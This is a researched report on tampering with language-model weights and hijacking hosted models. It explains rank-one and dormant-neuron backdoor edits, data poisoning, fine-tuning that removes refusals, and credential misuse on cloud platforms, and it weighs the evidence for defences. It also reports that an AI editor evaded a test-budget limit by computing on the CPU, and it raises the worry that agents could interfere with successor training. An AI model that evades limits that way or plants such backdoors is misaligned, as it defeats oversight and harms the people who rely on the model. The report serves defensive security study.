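# Tampering with model weights and unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models: how the attacks work and which defences hold

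## What has to be protected, and from whom

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next, appends that token and starts again. Models differ from one another almost entirely in their weights, the learned numbers, often billions of them, that determine what a model outputs. Tampering is hard to see because nobody writes these numbers by hand, and an engineer who looks at one of them cannot tell what it is for. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, contrasts this with ordinary software, in which developers write explicit instructions and security tools can flag a modified line. When a model learns a behaviour from poisoned training data, there is no such line to find.

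### From training run to paid answer

A model's weights are produced by training, which usually follows the sequence described in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST. In pre-training, the model is trained to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, much of it scraped from the internet. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights on a smaller and better collection, such as ideal answers written by people, and reinforcement learning adjusts them again to favour the answers that people prefer. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights to disk, called checkpoints, and one of the last becomes the product. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 140 gigabytes. Producing the weights of a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according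 to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field.

A server must keep the model's checkpoint loaded in its processors' memory to answer requests. The developer can publish the checkpoint files, which makes the model open-weight and lets anyone run it, or keep the files and sell access to a hosted copy. A customer of a hosted model never receives the weights. The customer's program sends text over the internet with a credential, usually an API key (a long secret string) or a short-lived login token from a cloud provider. The service checks the credential, runs the model and charges the account for every token of input and output text. Usually the service relies on the credential alone, so anyone who presents a valid one can use the model, and the credential's owner is billed.

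### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Security engineers protect three properties of a system, and Banerjee and Aarne apply the same three to AI. Confidentiality means that the weights, the training data, users' inputs and the model's outputs stay secret. Integrity means that nobody has altered the weights, the data or the systems that train and serve the model. Availability means that the service works when people need it. Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives are enough to protect availability, because outages cost revenue. They think confidentiality has had some attention, chiefly through the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* from the research institute RAND, but integrity has had too little. This ranking supports their case for more work on integrity, but the gap they identify is real. They know of no integrity framework that maps the threats and defines levels of security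 as RAND's does for theft.

Weight tampering, any unauthorised change to a model's weights, is an attack on integrity. LLMjacking is harder to classify. It means using someone else's language-model access or model server without permission, usually at their expense, and it can happen without any weights leaking or changing. It normally starts with a loss of confidentiality, through a leaked credential, and can also cause a loss of availability if the intruder's requests exhaust the owner's quota or budget. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth category for generative models, misuse, which means getting round the restrictions on what a model will produce. An intruder with a stolen key may want to do that too, but unauthorised requests on another firm's account are LLMjacking even if their content is harmless.

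### Tampering, theft and prompting

Not everyone draws the boundary of tampering in the same place. RAND's *Model Manipulation*, an entry in the security guide by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, covers an attacker who "alters, replaces, or steals a pretrained model" and plants malicious functions in the weights, architecture, configuration or execution environment. RAND lists four routes:

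- compromised components in the supply chain;
- insiders with access to development or deployment;
- entry through stolen credentials, misconfiguration or weak isolation;
- tampering while someone builds, packages or saves the model.

RAND rates the consequences as high and the difficulty as moderate, reasoning that public model repositories and weak checks on a model's origin have made the attack easier.

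The definition is sensible for a risk checklist, but it combines theft and alteration, which call for different defences. Theft requires only read access. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that a capable intruder can copy weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never know. A hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of a file changes, will reveal that a checkpoint has been altered but not that it has been copied. The threat model in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes an attacker who has already broken into the server and can read the weights unencrypted, but who still has to send an enormous quantity of data out over the network. Limiting outgoing traffic slows that attacker but does little against one who alters the file on the server.

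Many of a model's safeguards are in its weights, as *AI Security Priorities* observes, so a thief who steals the weights can remove the safeguards from their own copy and pass it on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push a legitimate developer towards caution. Altering a stolen copy endangers the public at large, whereas tampering in the strict sense endangers the people who rely on the model. Retraining a downloaded open-weight model, as its licence allows, becomes an attack only when the altered copy reaches users who take it for the original or for an honest improvement on it.

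Attacks through the prompt do not change the weights. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document or web page and hope that the model follows them. NIST's taxonomy calls this prompt injection, and it requires only the ability to send queries or to edit something the model will read. Changing the weights requires what Vassilev and colleagues call model control, which an attacker might get from openly released weights or from a service that lets customers fine-tune. An injected instruction works while the poisoned text is in the model's input, whereas altered weights affect every user until someone replaces the file. The two attacks can also be combined. Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker who can replace an operator's standing instructions to a model could include the phrase that triggers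 a behaviour planted in the weights.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks by what the attacker wants. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable, or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is easier to notice because a developer who regularly measures performance will see it fall. Banerjee and Aarne concede that a state has little reason to sabotage models yet, but they expect that to change once AI becomes central to weapons or critical infrastructure.

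Subversion can be as mild as a steady political slant, which evaluators can find by asking the model enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the planted behaviour appears only when a chosen input, the trigger, is present. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a coding model that writes subtly insecure code when the context suggests a US government codebase, and otherwise behaves well. Their extreme case is "secret loyalties", where a model would work for the attacker across all sorts of situations without a trigger. Backdoors were already feasible when they wrote, but they treated secret loyalties as a prospect for the near future.

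### Three grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about these attacks and defences varies widely in strength. Some attacks have been *seen in an incident*, meaning that someone carried them out against a real victim and a named party reported it. Others have been *shown in an experiment* by researchers, on systems they controlled. An experiment establishes that an attack can happen under stated conditions, but it is weak evidence of how often the attack does happen or how it would fare against an operator who was watching. The remaining claims are *advised only*, meaning that a standards body, a vendor or a think tank warns of an attack or recommends a measure based on expertise and reasoning, without an incident or experiment to support it. RAND's "moderate" and "high" belong in this last category, as does any ranking of likely attackers.

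Even sound advice is not proof that a measure works. An attack and its defence also need separate grades, because criminals may be making money from a technique when the only defence against it is a recommendation.

### Who the attackers are

For integrity attacks, Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely culprits, and insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. They leave out financially motivated criminals because tampering earns little compared with ransomware or selling stolen weights. The ranking for LLMjacking is probably nearly the reverse, because the thief gets computing time that someone else pays for. An attacker's access is therefore a better guide than motive to what a defender should protect. A single intelligence service could occupy several rows of the table below by recruiting an employee, buying a key and publishing a model.

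| Attacker | Can read | Can write | Can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Often the weights, training data and internal documents | Training data, checkpoints or live deployments, as far as the job allows | Internal models, including unreleased ones |
| Outside intruder | Whatever the captured machine or account can read, possibly unencrypted weights | Model files, if the captured account has write permission | Programs on the captured machine |
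| Publisher of a bad model | Nothing at first; after loading, whatever the victim's model server can reach | Every weight in the published file | Code hidden in an unsafe file format; tool requests that the victim's software carries out |
| Tenant on shared hardware | By design, nothing of a neighbour's | By design, nothing; a hardware weakness may allow bit flips in a neighbour's memory | The tenant's own programs, on the same machine as the victim's model |
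| Holder of a stolen key | The model's answers, and stored conversations if the permissions extend to them | Nothing with a call-only credential; deployments and fine-tuned models with a broader one | The model, at the owner's expense |
| AI agent | Any file or service its operator has opened to it | The same, which in a laboratory may include code and data for the next model | Commands and tools, at machine speed |

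Insider threats can come from any level of a company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists employees and contractors with privileged access, who may misuse a model or copy it. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives, who can override security controls, and junior researchers, who work with the training pipeline every day. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to withstanding criminal syndicates and insider threats, while others have made no public commitment. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

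What a malicious model can do depends heavily on the systems around it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a common workflow in which developers download a model from a public registry and connect it to tools, without anyone necessarily checking it for planted behaviour. A matching checksum does not help if the publisher of the malicious file also supplied it. Tanveer distinguishes a model that writes a request to run a command from a system that runs it, because the software between them may refuse. If that software and the account behind it are permissive, the damage can spread. *ModeLeak*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, describes how a poisoned public model, once a team had deployed it on Google's Vertex AI platform, could copy out the team's other models and its adapters, the small sets of extra weights that hold a firm's own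 fine-tuning.

The table includes the AI agent because, like an employee, it holds permissions. Banerjee and Aarne worry that an agent working inside an AI company could have goals its developer did not intend and interfere with the training of its successor.

### One identity, two crimes

One mistake can lead to both an unpaid bill and a corrupted model, as an invented example shows. Larkfield, a mid-sized insurer, has fine-tuned a model on its old claims and runs it on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its claims application sends each new claim to a deployment, a named running copy of the model, and gets back a recommendation to pay or to investigate. The application has its own cloud identity, and someone at Larkfield had to choose a role for that identity.

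Microsoft offers several roles. An identity with the role "Cognitive Services OpenAI User" can call models that are already running, but it cannot edit deployments, fine-tune models or view stored conversations. An identity with "Cognitive Services OpenAI Contributor" can do all four. Larkfield's developer needed the broader role on launch day to create the deployment but never removed it afterwards, and nobody noticed because nothing broke.

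Then a session token for that identity leaks. The first person to find it sends their own requests or resells the access, and Larkfield gets a large bill. This attack is called LLMjacking, and the narrower role would have permitted it too. The next person reads the permissions, uploads a small dataset, and fine-tunes a version of the model to recommend payment whenever a claim contains a certain odd phrase. They then deploy it under the name that the application already uses. The application keeps calling that name and gets sensible answers to ordinary claims. The intruder has given Larkfield a backdoored model without breaking into a storage system or seeing any weights.

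The permissions in this example come from Microsoft's documentation, and the attack is inferred from them rather than drawn from an incident or experiment. Using one identity that can only call the model and another that can change it is sound advice. Google Cloud acknowledges in *Agent Platform access control with IAM* that its predefined roles often carry more permissions than a customer needs, and describes a custom role that can request predictions from a model but cannot control the endpoint that serves it. OpenAI lets customers set permissions for a whole organisation or a single project, and applies the same permissions to its web dashboard and its API. An identity can still have more access than its role suggests. On Azure, an identity that is an owner or contributor of the entire subscription inherits those permissions, which override a narrower role on the model. Another role, "Cognitive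 Services Contributor", cannot call a model through Microsoft's login system but can copy the resource's API keys.

A tampered model can also lead to a stolen credential, as Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* (2026) showed in an experiment. The researchers attacked a model upload to Vertex AI without any access to the victim's cloud project. Google's software put uploads into a storage area whose default name an outsider could predict, and it did not check who owned that area. The researchers created the area first, in their own project. When the test victim uploaded a model, they had about two and a half seconds to replace the file before Google's service read it, and an automatic function did so in under one and a half. The replacement was in a format that can run code as it loads. Once the victim deployed it, the code sent out a credential belonging to the model-serving system. With that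 credential, the researchers could read model files from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including one complete set of trained weights.

The attack worked only if the default storage area did not yet exist in that region and the customer had not specified another. Unit 42 found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of Google's Python kit for the platform. Google added a random element to the storage area's name on 31 March 2026 and an ownership check on 15 April, in version 1.148.0.

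## What a small change to the weights can do

An attacker who can overwrite a model file, as Unit 42's researchers could, does not need to train a replacement. They can alter a tiny part of the victim's model and put it back. If the edit works, the model has a backdoor but otherwise answers almost exactly as before. The evidence comes from experiments rather than real attacks, and the edits often fail or visibly damage the model.

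### Why the rest of the model survives

Inside a language model, every token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model's layers transform these vectors mainly by multiplying them by matrices of weights. A matrix W turns an input vector k into an output vector Wk. Suppose the attacker's trigger reaches some layer as the vector k, and the attacker wants that layer to output v instead. Adding the following to W is enough:

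ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here kᵀ is k written as a row, and kᵀk is the sum of the squares of its entries. The bracketed term is the correction, the difference between the output the attacker wants and the output W already gives. For any input x, the edited matrix adds that correction multiplied by (kᵀx)/(kᵀk), which measures how much of k there is in x. This number is 1 when x is k, so the output becomes exactly v, and 0 when x is at right angles to k, so the output stays the same. The edit is called a rank-one update because every row of ΔW is a multiple of kᵀ.

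As a small example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which returns every input unchanged. Let k = (0, 1) be the input the attacker targets and v = (1, 1) the output they want. W sends k to (0, 1), so the correction, v − Wk, is (1, 0), and kᵀk is 1. The only non-zero entry in ΔW is a 1 in the top right corner, so the edited matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). It sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) and still leaves (1, 0) unchanged.

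The edit also changes the outputs for inputs that partly resemble k. For example, the vector (1, 1) used to come out as (1, 1) and now comes out as (2, 1). This leakage is the attacker's main difficulty. It is severe in two dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions two unrelated vectors are usually nearly perpendicular, so an attacker is much more likely to find a trigger whose vector barely overlaps with those of ordinary text.

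The toy example is unusual in that only one entry changes, because k lies along an axis. A typical k has non-zero numbers everywhere, so the same formula changes nearly every entry of the matrix by a very small amount. A small edit can therefore mean a few altered weights or millions of barely altered ones, and researchers have built working backdoors of both kinds.

### From weight poisoning to BadEdit

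The idea developed over about four years. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) trace it to Kurita and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that a backdoor planted in a pretrained language model could survive a later user's fine-tuning. Kurita's team called the attack weight poisoning and used training to plant the backdoor. In 2022 Hong and colleagues set the weights of neural networks directly, without training.

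Researchers developed model editing to correct a model's facts without retraining it. ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, finds weights in the middle of a model that help it recall a fact and changes them with a rank-one update. Their follow-up, MEMIT, edits thousands of facts at once. In 2023 the security firm Mithril Security used rank-one editing to make GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights, state a chosen falsehood. The firm then uploaded the edited model to the public registry Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

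BadEdit (Li and colleagues, 2024) combined the two lines of work by treating a backdoor as one more piece of knowledge to edit in, so that the trigger cues the model to recall the attacker's output. Later work extended this from fixed labels to free text, but according to *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), attackers using such edits lose exact control of the wording as the output gets longer. These methods also needed an expert, since in all of them, as *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out, a human researcher chose the layer, gathered the background statistics and derived the update rule.

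### One method on eighteen models

Tanveer tested how widely a sparse edit works across 18 checkpoints from 14 architecture families, ranging from 124 million to 31.3 billion weights. The method repeatedly finds weights that strongly influence a chosen output and changes them slightly. In the basic test, the output was a short marker word, and a run counted as a success if the marker appeared anywhere in one generated answer.

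The best result came from Phi-2, an open model. The run took 300 steps and 332 seconds, and it changed 6,092 of the model's 2,779,683,840 weights, or about 0.0002%.

Tanveer measured the side effects with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the original model gives token i the probability p(i) and the edited model gives it q(i), the divergence is

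D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i))

summed over every token that could come next. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows when the edited model gives low probability to tokens that the original favoured. On Phi-2 the average was 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. For comparison, a choice between two equally likely tokens would produce that figure if the odds moved from 50% to about 50.3%. The two models also agreed on the likeliest next token at every position tested.

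This is limited evidence that the edit is invisible, because the measurement covers only eight fixed prompts and compares predictions along the text of those prompts, not the complete answers that the models would write. A buyer cannot tell from it whether the edited Phi-2 still codes, translates or holds a long conversation as well as the original. For comparison, Tanveer reports that two copies of GPT-2, fine-tuned identically except for the random seed, differed by 0.0566, several thousand times as much. But GPT-2 is a different and much smaller model, so this gives only a rough sense of how much harmless variation to expect.

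Tanveer compared six edited models with their originals in this way, and only Phi-2 stayed under the study's own limit of 0.01 on its worst prompt. Phi-4-mini did produce the marker, but the edit damaged the model so badly that anyone using it would notice. Its perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went from about 33 to nearly 10,900.

The insertion itself failed on several models, and on others it depended on the settings.

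| Result with the short marker | Models |
|---|---|
| Exact output at the default edit size | GPT-2, Phi-2, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B |
| Exact output only with a larger edit | OLMo-2-7B, gpt-oss-20b |
| Exact output with three of the four triggers tried | Gemma-2-2B |
| No exact output | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, StableLM-1.6B, Gemma-4-31B |
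| Incomplete run, or a different target | Mamba-2-2.7B, RWKV-7-2.9B |

These were mostly single runs with different triggers and budgets, so the table does not give success rates. A failed run also does not mean that a model is immune. The attack on Gemma-2 failed with one trigger but worked with three others, and Zeng and colleagues report success with a different method on Gemma-4-31B, where Tanveer's run failed.

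Some of the successful edits did not survive rounding of the weights. When Tanveer rounded the edited weights to four bits each, the exact marker disappeared in every model tested, and on Phi-2 rounding to eight bits was enough. Operators often quantise models to save memory, so they may occasionally destroy a backdoor by accident. This is not a reliable defence, because the rounding in these tests was cruder than the formats people deploy, and an attacker who expects quantisation can design an edit to survive it.

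Because a marker word is harmless, Tanveer also tried to make models write a structured request of the kind that an agent's software might carry out. Of ten models with recorded runs for both the short marker and the structured request, three (GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B) produced the whole request. Phi-2's best score was 0.22 out of 1 after 10,000 steps. So no model in the study had both very low drift and a complete tool request. Even the complete requests were only printed as text, which Tanveer again warns is different from executing a tool call.

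### Backdoors aimed at agents

Zeng and colleagues, at Microsoft, came closer to the dangerous case by targeting models that run commands in a terminal. Their method, Lazarus, relies on neurons that the model barely uses. A neuron in a language model is a unit that responds to some pattern in its input and adds a vector to the layer's output. Zeng and colleagues call a neuron dormant if it adds almost nothing on ordinary text. They found that silencing 128 dormant neurons in the last layer produced a mean KL divergence below 0.001, both in a model with 8 billion weights and in one with 27 billion. By a standard inequality, that corresponds to an average shift in next-token probabilities of about two percentage points at most. An attacker can therefore overwrite a few dormant neurons without removing anything the model was using.

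Each overwritten neuron makes the model more likely to output one token of the attacker's command, so a longer command needs more neurons. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer were enough. After fitting the edit on 23 recorded agent sessions, Zeng and colleagues found the full command in 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those without it. The attack was less reliable on Qwen3.6-27B, where editing six neurons worked in 51.0% of triggered sessions with 23 examples and in 83.7% with 2,393. The paper's abstract describes the two models as "equally vulnerable", which is hard to reconcile with these results.

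The percentages come from replaying recorded sessions and checking the model's predictions, so they don't measure how often break-ins succeed. They also depend on the format an agent expects for its commands. When Zeng and colleagues tried one edit on an agent format it had not been fitted to, the edited model produced the exact action 40% of the time. Even so, the limit on length protects victims very little, because a command of a few tokens can download and run a much longer program.

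According to Zeng and colleagues, Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, produced the central idea in February 2026 while running the model Opus 4.5. The researchers spent the following months formalising and testing it.

### Language models as weight editors

A language model that can invent an editing method may also be able to do the editing. Two studies from November 2026 tested this, and one gave the model much more help than the other.

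Wang and colleagues used five language models as editors. Each editor received only a target model's weights and a plain-language description of the backdoor. It had no examples from the task, could not run the target model or compute gradients, and got no test results back. The targets were a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a larger image classifier called ResNet-18, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories. For the news task, the trigger was a word added to the end of an article, and the edited model was supposed to label any article with that ending as sport.

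The table gives the share of triggered inputs that each edited model misclassified as the attacker wanted. The last column gives the news model's accuracy on ordinary articles, which was 94.79% before editing.

| Editor | Digits | ResNet-18 | News | News accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0.88% | 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 100% | 0.94% | 80.73% |
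| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 3.45% | 75.52% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.29% | 0.99% | 94.75% |

Before any edits, the news model, the only language model in the study, already mislabelled 0.94% of the triggered articles as sport. Four of the five editors achieved essentially no increase over that rate. GPT-6 Astra succeeded by changing 119,300 weights, about 0.02% of the total, compared with six weights on the digit network.

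The number of altered weights did not reliably predict the damage. Among the successful edits to ResNet-18, DeepSeek's changed the fewest weights and did the most harm. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.96% to 69.47%, a drop that routine accuracy tests would have caught, and the edited model put nearly a quarter of the untriggered images from other classes into the attacker's class.

Wang and colleagues did not have complete records of the editing attempts, so their figures describe only the edited models that were returned, not how often a new request would succeed or how often an editor would refuse. The news model only had to choose among four labels, which is much easier to subvert than free writing. The tests compared articles with and without the trigger, so they don't show whether a similar word would also set off the behaviour.

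Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this using DeepSeek Flash, set to low reasoning effort, as the editor. It still had no gradients and no hint about where to edit, but it had several hundred labelled reviews and could run a limited number of tests on the target model. In early trials the editor got round this limit by computing predictions on the CPU, so the researchers rebuilt the workspace to prevent it.

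The backdoor was a harmless one that made the edited model call a positive review negative when a single symbol appeared directly after the word "Sentiment:". The model had to behave normally in five control conditions: with no symbol, with the symbol inside the review, and with three near-misses in the right place, such as the symbol doubled or followed by a full stop. Liu and colleagues ran 18 sessions, three for each combination of three small language models and two sets of reviews, from the film site IMDb and the business directory Yelp. An edit had to pass a hidden check before the editor could submit it. The researchers then shut the editor down, reloaded the edited weights in a fresh process and tested them on more than 4,000 other reviews from each site.

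All 18 sessions produced a working backdoor. On average, the trigger symbol flipped 99.2% of positive reviews from the site used for editing and 97.6% of those from the other site. Before editing, it had flipped between 0.7% and 5.1%. General ability barely changed. Average scores on seven multiple-choice benchmarks rose by 0.07 percentage points, and scores on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 0.9 points, or 1.7 under stricter marking. A session cost $1.74 in fees on average and took 16.5 minutes with one consumer graphics card.

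The editor's first attempts leaked badly, raising errors on the worst near-miss by 25 to 55 percentage points. It revised each edit about four times before the leakage fell below 4 points. Feedback probably explains much of the difference from Wang and colleagues, whose DeepSeek editor failed on the news task and damaged the model. But the tasks and targets also differed, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

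The sessions included both kinds of small edit. In 17 of them, the editor changed an entire matrix slightly, much as the rank-one formula does for a typical k. One of these edits altered 22.47 million of the matrix's 22.54 million entries but changed its norm, a measure of its overall size, by only about half a percent. In the remaining session, the editor rewrote a single neuron, which has 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion weights. This edit gave the cleanest result, with no measured change on ordinary reviews.

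Edits fitted on the shorter Yelp reviews were less selective on IMDb, where errors on the worst near-miss rose by 9 to 10 points. Overall accuracy could hide this change, because fewer mistakes on negative reviews offset the extra mistakes on positive ones. Liu and colleagues used one editor, one prompt template, two English datasets and target models of at most three billion weights. They showed that a cheap model can plant a narrow classification backdoor when it can test its own work. Neither study tested whether it could plant a working command in a large agent.

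### Fine-tuning away the safeguards

Removing a behaviour can be as useful to an attacker as adding one. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can undo this training. Fine-tuning usually alters almost every weight a little. Attackers can also remove refusals with fewer resources by using LoRA, which limits the change in each matrix to a sum of a few rank-one updates.

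*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights withstand nine tampering attacks. Five of the models came with a published defence already built in. Most of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful material. Two use harmless data, to imitate a customer who weakens the safeguards by accident, and one disturbs the model's internal vectors while it runs. The researchers ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack to find the most damaging settings.

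The main measure, StrongREJECT, scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack could count as successful even if it left a model that complied with every request but had lost its knowledge. When the limit was not applied, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%.

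The worst attack on each of the 21 models raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 while leaving its abilities largely intact. Among models of 7 to 8 billion weights without special defences, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger size did not help, as Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 in a smaller trial with only 64 harmful examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

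*TamperBench* also tested training methods meant to make safeguards harder to remove, and none held against a full-strength attack. TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, came closest. A published version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened with TAR had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the ordinary version. But even before any attack, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18%, compared with 45% for the ordinary model, and few developers would release a model with that large a loss.

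Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models of about 8 billion weights. Four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended figure on both models trained to follow instructions. CTRL and T-Vaccine badly damaged the Llama models' abilities and did not keep them safe. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

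Some defences worked against a weaker attacker. The researchers limited the attacker to 64 training steps and to data in which only 2% of the examples were harmful, and tuned two of the defences against that attack. Booster then cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR cut the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, every score was again at least 0.82. This kind of protection might suit a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and can restrict their data and training time, but it offers little against an attacker who can set those limits.

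According to a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training steps, while outside testers put the best defences at several hundred. In February 2026, the *TamperBench* abstract named a method called Triplet as a leading defence, but the abstract of the version for the KDD conference in August says that current defences largely fail.

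Publishing a model's weights makes tampering harder to resist because it removes most of the defender's chances to intervene. A company that hosts a model can screen the training data that customers upload, change how the fine-tuning runs, or test and repair the model afterwards. All of these require control over the fine-tuning. Once the weights are published or stolen, the attacker has that control and can try as many settings as their computing budget allows, then keep the best result. The only remaining defence is whatever the developer trained into the model before release. *TamperBench* concentrated on one such defence, training a model to refuse. A developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The benchmark can also evaluate that approach, but Hossain and colleagues left it for later work.

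## Guarding weights during training and storage

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it controls who can access them and can record every intended change to them. But an attacker may not need to open a weight file to alter the weights, because they depend on the training data and on the code that reads it.

### Five places to make a change

The table describes a typical arrangement rather than any one company's.

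| Place | Who can usually write to it | What would reveal a change | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | For pre-training, anyone who publishes on the web; for fine-tuning, staff, contractors and data suppliers | Filters; comparison with a hashed copy of the dataset | Poison already present when the developer made the copy |
| Training code | The project's researchers, and maintainers of shared libraries | Code review, version history, a repeat run with a different result | Code altered on the training machine, outside version control |
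| Saved checkpoints | The training job, storage administrators, often the whole team | A hash recorded at the save | A change made before the job computed the hash |
| Model store | Release engineers and automated pipelines | Comparison with the hash of the approved checkpoint | A swap by someone who can replace the recorded hash too |
| Deployment step | Whoever chooses the file that the servers load | A hash check when the server loads the file | A swap after the last check |

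The later an attacker changes a model, the fewer training or deployment steps the change has to survive. The effect of poisoned pre-training data must last through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas an edit to the finished weights file has to survive only deployment, which may include quantisation.

### What 250 documents can do

Pre-training data is the easiest of these places for an outsider to reach. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens.

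In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

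Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 tokens picked at random, so the backdoor only made the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work with 100.

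The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning it took no more documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

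The study is much weaker evidence about dangerous backdoors in finished products. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor they planted, which switched the model from English to German. They also put the poison into the dataset themselves, so the experiment does not show how many documents would get past a developer's filters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that writing gibberish is a far simpler behaviour than stealing data, and that frontier models are much larger than any in the study.

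Banerjee and Aarne use the result to argue that filters must be extraordinarily accurate. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker must plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. At the study's average of 1,680 tokens each, that is 420 million tokens, or about 0.0004% of a dataset of 100 trillion. (They assume 1,150 tokens per document and get 287 million.) That share is tiny, but the study's finding is that the share is the wrong measure. Writing and hosting 250,000 documents is a much bigger and more conspicuous job than writing 250.

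The greater danger is an attacker who knows how the filter works and writes documents that always pass. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep the filter's design secret, divide knowledge of it between teams, and regularly test the filter on known-bad samples to check that nobody has weakened it.

They also state that this kind of poisoning has already happened. In their account, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories. The source they cite is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the DeepSeek case is best treated as the attacker's own claim. In an earlier essay, Banerjee described a similar case as an accident. He wrote that xAI's Grok 4 had trained on posts full of Pliny's prompts for getting round safeguards, and that the text "!Pliny" was enough to switch its safeguards off.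 At the time, he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned public repositories.

### Interference from inside ByteDance

The best-known case of someone disrupting a company's training runs involved an insider. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern from its commercialisation technology team. The company later said he had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt a research project's training because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. It also said its official projects and other business were unaffected (TechNode, 2024).

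That October, rumours described a far larger incident involving more than 8,000 graphics processors and millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated", Mo and Goh (2024) reported for Reuters. The company sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The intern had repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*.

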